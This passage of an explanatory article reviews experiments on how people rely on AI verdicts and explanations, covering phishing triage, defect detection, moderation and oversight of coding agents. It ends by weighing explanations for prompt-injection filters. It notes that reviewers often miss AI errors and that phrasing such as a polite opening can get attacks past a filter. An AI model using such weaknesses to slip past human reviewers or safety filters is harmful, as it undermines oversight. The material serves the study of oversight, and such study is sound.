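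The same pattern appeared in a trial with professionals. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing triage agent on 167 security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdict and could open a short justification, while the control group had no help from AI.

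The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing the verdict and substituting a justification that fitted the email.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's response | With agent | Without agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, agent right | Calls it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Calls it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious, agent right | Calls it malicious | 88% | 82% |
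| Harmless, agent wrong | Calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. One in 20 of the agent's "harmless" labels was a planted mistake. For every 100 emails labeled harmless, the agent's help would prevent about 20 false alarms and add about 1.5 missed attacks. This reduces the total number of errors, but it does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

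The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, because the same group saw both. The two groups also saw the emails in different orders.

In the product's normal setting, analysts never see emails that the agent calls harmless. Bono thinks the trial supports this setting, since analysts would probably agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and they would have caught none if those emails had been hidden from them.

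*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reported more favourable results with 24 security analysts and students. They classified alerts correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the recommendation), and 82% with a confidence bar that opened into a rationale. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, and novices tended to trust fluent rationales too much.

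This evidence is weak because each person saw only four alerts per style, and Rajhans doesn't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong. But counterfactuals could plausibly help, since they give an analyst something specific to check.

### Explanations that people could check

The best results for explanations come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Siemens factory workers looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, and 113 radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and in one of the two conditions they also saw a heat map. The study measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

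| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers got better at both following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. They could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product to see whether a component was missing. A shadow on an X-ray is probably harder to resolve by looking again. The radiologists followed more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, and their decisions improved overall because the AI was usually right.

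A heat map can help without being faithful. If it directs a worker to the place where a component is missing, the worker can find the defect whether or not the network used that part of the image. Similarly, a highlighted phrase in a prompt could help a moderator find a threat.

Content moderators also worked faster with explanations that pointed to something specific. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A general description of the broken rule saved no time, but labelled highlights, which marked the target of an attack and the abusive words, saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%) with no significant change in accuracy.

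People wrote the labels behind those highlights, and the researchers made sure 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation. The best available model for producing such explanations had an F1 of only 53%. The saving is therefore closer to what a very good explanation system might achieve than to what moderators would get from an existing one.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy for over-reliance. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German criminal law. One version of the assistant suggested a single provision and gave a reason. Another gave arguments for and against several provisions without choosing one. When the AI was wrong, people chose the correct provision more often with the second version. The single suggestion made people faster when it was right,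 but it didn't improve the reasons they wrote in their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse.

### Reviewing guard models and agents

No published experiment seems to compare how people review a guard model's flags with and without attributions computed on that model. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) comes close. Its participants saw a heat map, a counterfactual or no explanation while reviewing tweets that a hate-speech detector had flagged. The study examined efficiency and psychological effects, and whether these differed between groups of people. Because the detector had flagged every tweet, the study can't show whether explanations make people miss hate speech that a detector lets through.

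In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident, partly because their generic checks couldn't reveal them.

More information about what an agent did may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, so a team that relied on users' opinions would probably have judged the interface a success.

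### Experts who explain away a fault

Data scientists know how models work, but they can still miss problems when using explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists examined an income predictor using either SHAP plots or an additive model's curves. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, and participants noticed an average of 2.5.

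One problem was a false age of 38, which the researchers had given to 10% of the high earners. The predictions jumped at that age, but only four people found this suspicious. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. Those who saw the scrambled explanations had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for deployment. Across both groups, only about a third rated its readiness as neutral or low. For any one plot, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant.

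Some participants also assumed that a feature the model found important was a cause of the outcome. One approved of the model because it "correctly" gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, since they are more likely to inherit. The plot shows only that the model uses marital status. The participant supplied the inheritance explanation, and could have found an equally plausible one for the opposite effect. In a safety setting, someone who made the same assumption could change whatever a crash predictor ranks highest and expect fewer crashes.

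People with more experience and people who read the plots more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. Training may therefore help, although this correlation doesn't prove it.

### Four uses of an explanation

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what someone will do with it.

| Use | Cost if the explanation is wrong | Proportionate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next test | A wasted test | A plausible explanation |
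| Correcting training data | Wasted retraining, or a worse classifier | Inspection of the examples, and trial models tested on data from another source |
| Answering an appeal against a flag | An unfair block, a dangerous release, or a false reason given to a user | A fresh judgement of the content, and controlled edits on the filter that flagged it |
| Approving a classifier for deployment | The same error on every similar input until someone notices | Error rates on new data and attacks, tests for suspected shortcuts, and a trial with reviewers |

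A plausible explanation is enough to choose a test, because the test will show whether the explanation was right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their model put a large weight on bathrooms, guessed that extra bathrooms would produce a bad prediction, and made up a flat with extra bathrooms as a test case. They would have lost little if the guess had been wrong. But a reassuring explanation is a poor reason to skip a test, since a heat map can look sensible while the classifier relies on length or tone.

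Correcting training data takes more evidence because the correction can make the filter worse. If an explanation suggests that a filter overreacts to "ignore", developers can count how many harmless training prompts contain the word and add more if there are few. They should then train several trial models with and without the additions, and compare their false alarms and missed attacks. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the old filter if the new models reliably do better. Developers can also undo a mistake if they keep the old filter.

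When someone appeals a flagged prompt, a reviewer should decide whether it breaks the rules, ideally before seeing the filter's score or the explanation. Explaining why the filter flagged it is a separate task, and the explanation must be about that prompt and the deployed filter at the threshold used at the time. A general finding about the word "ignore" isn't enough, because the filter may have flagged this prompt for something else. Even a correct explanation doesn't decide the appeal, because a filter can react to a harmless word in a prompt that really is an attack.

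Approval is different because it covers inputs that nobody has seen yet, including prompts from people trying to get past the filter. An explanation of a few familiar prompts, however sensible it looks, gives almost no evidence of how the classifier will handle those inputs, and no later test will catch a mistaken approval before the classifier reaches the public. Developers need to measure recall and false alarms at the threshold they will use. If people will review the classifier's verdicts, developers should also test those reviewers with planted misses and false alarms, as Bono did, and include a group that sees the verdict without the explanation.

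An explanation can still help stop a deployment. If it suggests that a polite opening gets attacks past the filter, and controlled edits confirm this, the developers have good reason to withhold approval until they fix the filter.
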